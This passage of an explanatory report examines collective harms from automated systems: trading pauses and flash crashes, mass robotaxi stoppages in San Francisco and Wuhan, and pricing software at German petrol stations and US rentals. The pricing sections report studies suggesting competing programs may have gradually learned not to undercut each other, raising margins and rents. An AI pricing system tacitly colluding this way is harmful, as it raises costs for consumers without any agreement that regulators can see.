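CME Group credits the five-second pause with giving participants time to supply liquidity, and the price began to recover almost immediately. A single case can't show that the price would have kept falling without the pause. But the timing fits the idea that the shortage of buyers was momentary, since five seconds is too short for most people to reassess the value of American companies.

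The same kind of pause may have worsened the pound's fall in October 2016. When sterling futures fell, an automatic rule paused trading in them on CME's exchange, while banks and other firms kept trading pounds directly. Some dealers use the futures price as a guide and may have withdrawn when they lost it. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, a Bank of England paper, gives this as a possible reason why the pound fell further than the sell orders implied, but nobody has established how much the pause contributed.

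Share markets have had similar problems with pauses that cover only part of the market. After 2010, US exchanges adopted rules that halt trading in a single share or fund when its price moves too far. On 24 August 2015, these rules caused well over a thousand halts, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who needed those prices to value other investments had to guess them.

Pauses can also encourage selling if investors expect one. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when a share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. After the first halt, investors could sell only until the index fell another two percentage points. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities abandoned the rule. US markets halted for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, at a threshold of 7%, with the next threshold at 13%. Trading resumed each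 time. A pause can give buyers time to return, but prices often kept falling after these halts because the pandemic was a real reason to sell.

The fault that closed CME's markets on 28 November 2025 gives some idea of what a long halt does. In the first hour of daytime corn trading after the markets reopened, one measure of price movement was just over five times its level on the previous ten trading days, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025). Orders and news had accumulated while nobody could trade. But many traders are away the day after Thanksgiving, when the fault occurred, so the outage may not account for the whole difference.

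### Recent shocks and AI agents

Fast, self-reinforcing price moves have continued. On 7 April 2025, US shares jumped and fell back within about half an hour after a false report that the government might delay new tariffs. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices plunged after a real threat of tariffs. Trading platforms, following ordinary automatic rules, then closed more than $19 billion of investments made with borrowed money, which added to the selling.

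Outsiders cannot easily determine what part AI agents play in such moves. Public market data show prices and quantities, but not whether a person, a simple program or a language model placed an order. Regulators' detailed records from 2010 and 2014 identified accounts and firms, but researchers still had to infer their strategies from how they traded. The Bank of England's concerns about AI investors therefore rest mainly on simulations and on older episodes like these.

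### Why a few crashes cannot locate a critical share

These episodes don't show a particular share of automated trading at which trouble starts. The fast traders' share was lower on the day of the 2010 crash than on the three calm days before it. In October 2014, principal trading firms' share of the whole day's trading was about the same as on ordinary days. It rose only during the jump, when banks did a smaller part of the trading, so the increase was at least partly a result of the disturbance.

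Studying only crashes also leaves out the many days when programs did the same share of trading and no crash happened. And there are too few crashes to estimate how often they happen. If a market has one flash crash in five years, the true rate could, by standard statistics, be as low as one in 200 years or as high as one a year. A second market with a different automated share and no crash in the same period might be safer, or it might have been lucky. Collecting more data would take years, during which the exchanges, the rules and the programs would all change.

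Regulators could learn faster from daily measurements, such as how far a sale of a given size moves the price and how much further the price moves as other programs respond. If those responses grew as programs did more of the trading, regulators would have a warning before the next crash, much as measuring whether slowdowns grow from car to car can reveal an unstable road before a jam forms.

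## Robotaxi fleets and pricing software in use

Robotaxis and pricing software have both caused collective harm in ordinary commercial use. In just over three months, two robotaxi fleets blocked roads across a city, although they were a tiny part of its traffic. In Germany, pricing software seems to have raised petrol stations' margins, but only where all local competitors used it.

### Cars waiting for answers in San Francisco

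On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits in place until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

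The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops with causes other than dark traffic signals, such as heavy traffic. Most crossings went well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

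The few failures still mattered. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops, since only 829 cars were there.)

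#### How a queue appears suddenly

A queue for remote help also has a threshold. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If cars send 18, nobody waits long. If they send 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next to ask waits 15 minutes. In the same blackout, a fleet half the size would send 12.5 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. The threshold depends on the number of cars per remote worker, not on the cars' share of the city's traffic. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors that ratio, according to SFCTA.

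Cars stuck in a queue can also create more work. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. Setting that order is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes address the queue of requests about dark signals, but another event that confuses many cars at once, such as an earthquake, could produce a different queue.

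### Over a hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police said the first cars stopped at 8:57 pm, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some cars halted in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, and other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Nobody was hurt, but the longest passenger wait was nearly two hours.

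One passenger spent that long on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes, after the car stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the doors would open, but the passenger stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

The size of the fleet is uncertain. AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports hundreds of cars in the city and more than 1,000 across the company. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports more than 1,000 in Wuhan. By either count, robotaxis were a tiny share of the city's traffic, and many of them apparently didn't stop.

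The cause is uncertain too. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. An automated message in one car mentioned a network issue. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A July article on the Chinese site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states the lost connection as fact. But Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

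If Zhu is right, each car may have followed a sensible rule to stop when it could no longer reach the system that supervises it. Stopping is probably the safest choice for one car on a quiet street, but it is a bad choice when a hundred cars do it at once, many of them on roads where passengers have nowhere safe to get out.

#### Where the cars stopped

Suppose an elevated road has three lanes that each carry 1,800 cars an hour, and 4,500 cars an hour want to use it. If a stopped robotaxi blocks one lane, capacity falls from 5,400 to 3,600 cars an hour, and the queue behind it grows by 900 cars an hour. After two hours, 1,800 cars are waiting, and once the lane reopens, the queue takes another two hours to clear. By then, the stopped car has delayed other people by a total of 3,600 hours. If it had reached the hard shoulder, it would have caused almost no delay.

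The harm therefore depended on how many cars stopped, where they stopped and for how long. If the few per cent of automated cars that might calm stop-and-go waves on a motorway all stopped on it, they would be more than enough to block it.

#### The pause in permits

Regulators treated the stoppage as a problem for the whole industry. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended, but competitors kept running the cars they already had.

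China gradually began issuing robotaxi permits again after a safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that by 3 August people could again order Baidu's robotaxis in three districts of Wuhan.

China then published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). According to the July article on ifeng, the final draft requires the car to find a reasonable course of action with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This requirement would be directly relevant to both stoppages. Such a rule can limit the damage from a lost connection even if nobody knows why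 it failed, but it would not protect against a faulty software update that every car had already installed.

### Equal averages and unequal worst days

Fleet operators usually report safety per car or per mile, which doesn't show whether faults are separate or shared. For example, two fleets of 1,000 cars could have the same breakdown rate per car. In the first, each car has an independent 0.001 chance of breaking down on any day. In the second, there is a 0.001 chance each day of a shared fault that stops every car.

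| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stopped cars | 37% | 99.9% |
| Standard deviation (cars) | 1 | 32 |
| Typical worst day in ten years (cars) | 6 | 1,000 |

*The shared fault has a 97% chance of happening at least once in ten years.*

The second fleet would look better in a short pilot. Over 100 days, the first fleet would have about 100 breakdowns, while the second would have a 90% chance of having none. Anyone comparing their records would probably choose the second fleet, even though it can block a city.

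The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because there are only so many crews to remove them. Ten crews that each need half an hour per car can clear six cars in half an hour, but would need 50 hours to clear 1,000. Doubling the fleet would raise the number of cars stopped on a typical worst day from about six to nine if faults are separate, and from 1,000 to 2,000 if the fault is shared.

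Operators can reduce this risk without making any individual car more reliable. If they divide the second fleet between two independent control systems, each with the same 0.001 chance of failure, the average stays at one car a day, but the usual failure now stops 500 cars, and all 1,000 stop only about once in a million days. Failures happen twice as often, which may be acceptable if a city can cope with 500 stopped cars but not 1,000. The two systems would have to be separate in every important respect, though, because if they use the same mobile network, one failure could still stop both.

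Neither stoppage matches the extreme case, since most of Waymo's cars kept driving and only part of Baidu's fleet seems to have stopped. Two events are too few to estimate how often shared faults happen, and they do not show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers on an ordinary day.

### Petrol prices when one station or both use software

Pricing software can cause collective harm without any fault. The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues. It appeared as a working paper in 2020 and, in revised form, in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers could follow prices minute by minute. But no public record showed which stations had bought pricing software.

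Pricing software became widely available to fuel stations in Germany in 2017. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from three measures: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. A program can monitor prices constantly, so a station's behavior should change almost as soon as it adopts one. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the measures changed abruptly at nearly the same time.

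A station manager might buy pricing software because profits are rising or falling, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from adoption across the rest of its brand. A head office that equips hundreds of stations is unlikely to be reacting to conditions at one of them.

| Local market | Change in margins, 2020 version |
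|---|---|
| Adopters with competitors nearby | +9% |
| Adopters without competitors nearby | No clear change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No clear change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The margin is the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. If it starts at 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise adds just over 2 cents, which few drivers would notice on any one visit. The published version reaches the same conclusion and finds that margins in three-station markets also rise only when all three stations adopt the software.

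#### Why one adopter may not be enough

One possible explanation is how quickly a competitor responds to a price cut. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent, it sells 800 litres an hour and earns €72 an hour until the other matches the cut. After that, both earn €45 an hour for the rest of a 12-hour day.

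A station has a reason to cut its price if its competitor responds slowly, but not if the competitor responds quickly. If the competitor takes three hours to respond, the station gains €66 from the cut and then loses €45. If the competitor responds in five minutes, the station gains less than €2 and then loses about €60.

When only one of two competing stations has the software, it gains by cutting its price because its competitor is slow to respond. Once both can respond within minutes, neither gains from a price cut, so a high price can last without any agreement between them. Laboratory markets with two sellers showed a similar jump in prices when both sellers were programs.

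This explanation doesn't account for the timing. If fast responses were enough, margins should have risen within weeks, but in the 2020 version they began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers took the delay as a sign that the programs were gradually learning not to undercut each other. Managers might instead have changed the programs' settings as they gained experience, and price data alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

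#### Objections to the German evidence

The study's weakest point is that it infers software adoption from how often and how quickly stations change their prices. A chain that reorganised its pricing department might show the same changes without new software. Random mistakes in classifying stations would usually make the estimated effect too small. It would be more serious if a brand adopted software at the same time as another policy that raised margins, because the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of that policy.

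Weaker competition is a more likely explanation for the higher margins than better demand prediction. Software that predicts demand better could charge more when drivers are in a hurry, but it should also raise margins at stations without competitors, and those margins showed no clear change. There was also no effect when only one of two competing stations adopted the software. The higher margins don't prove, however, that the programs learned to collude.

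Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), a study of online shops that sell allergy medicines, describes another way prices can rise. Shops that could change their prices more often charged less than slower ones. A slow shop that knows a faster one will always undercut it has less to gain from a low price, so both may end up charging more than if they set prices at the same time. In that situation, one fast seller is enough to weaken competition. The threshold of two in the German markets may therefore depend on how the software works and how customers choose.

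### Landlords and hotels that share a supplier

Many US landlords get recommended rents from the same company's software. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a study by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim that first appeared in 2023, found that buildings with the software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, as an efficient seller would. But the study's economic model fitted the data better when it assumed that landlords with the same software were setting prices together, which the researchers estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected buildings. In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month. The estimates differ this much because they depend on assumptions about what rents would otherwise have been.

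In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, the best-known supplier, that would stop the company from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. Any confidential data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. Three months earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, ruling that competitors don't restrain trade just by each licensing the same pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

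These cases and rules clarify what companies may do, but they don't measure how prices change as more sellers adopt software. Most of them focus on shared data and agreements, and would not affect two petrol stations that bought programs from different suppliers, exchanged no information and still stopped undercutting each other.

### Why the national share can mislead

A national adoption rate is a poor guide to how many drivers face higher prices. Suppose each market has two stations, and margins rise by 28% only where both use pricing software. If a share *s* of stations adopts at random, both stations in a market adopt with probability *s*², and the average rise is 28% × *s*². The average can be very different if adopters are instead clustered or spread out.

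| Stations with software | One per market where possible | Placed at random | Always in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| 100% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

*Average rise in margins across all markets.*

If 50% of stations nationwide use pricing software, the average rise could be anything from zero to 14%. Even a correct average does not show how unevenly the cost is spread. If 20% of stations adopt at random, the average rise is only 1.1%, but it consists of a 28% rise in one market out of 25 and no rise in the others. A competition authority would need to know which nearby competitors both use the software, and to keep monitoring them for more than a year after the second one adopts.

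To prepare for more robotaxi stoppages, a city needs to map which cars depend on the same network, software or remote staff, and to know how many could stop at once, even if they are spread thinly across town.

A pilot's design can hide the effect of pricing software on margins. If a petrol company tested the software at one station in every two-station market, half of all stations would have it, but margins might not change. Extending it to the other half could then raise margins by 28% in all these markets about a year later.
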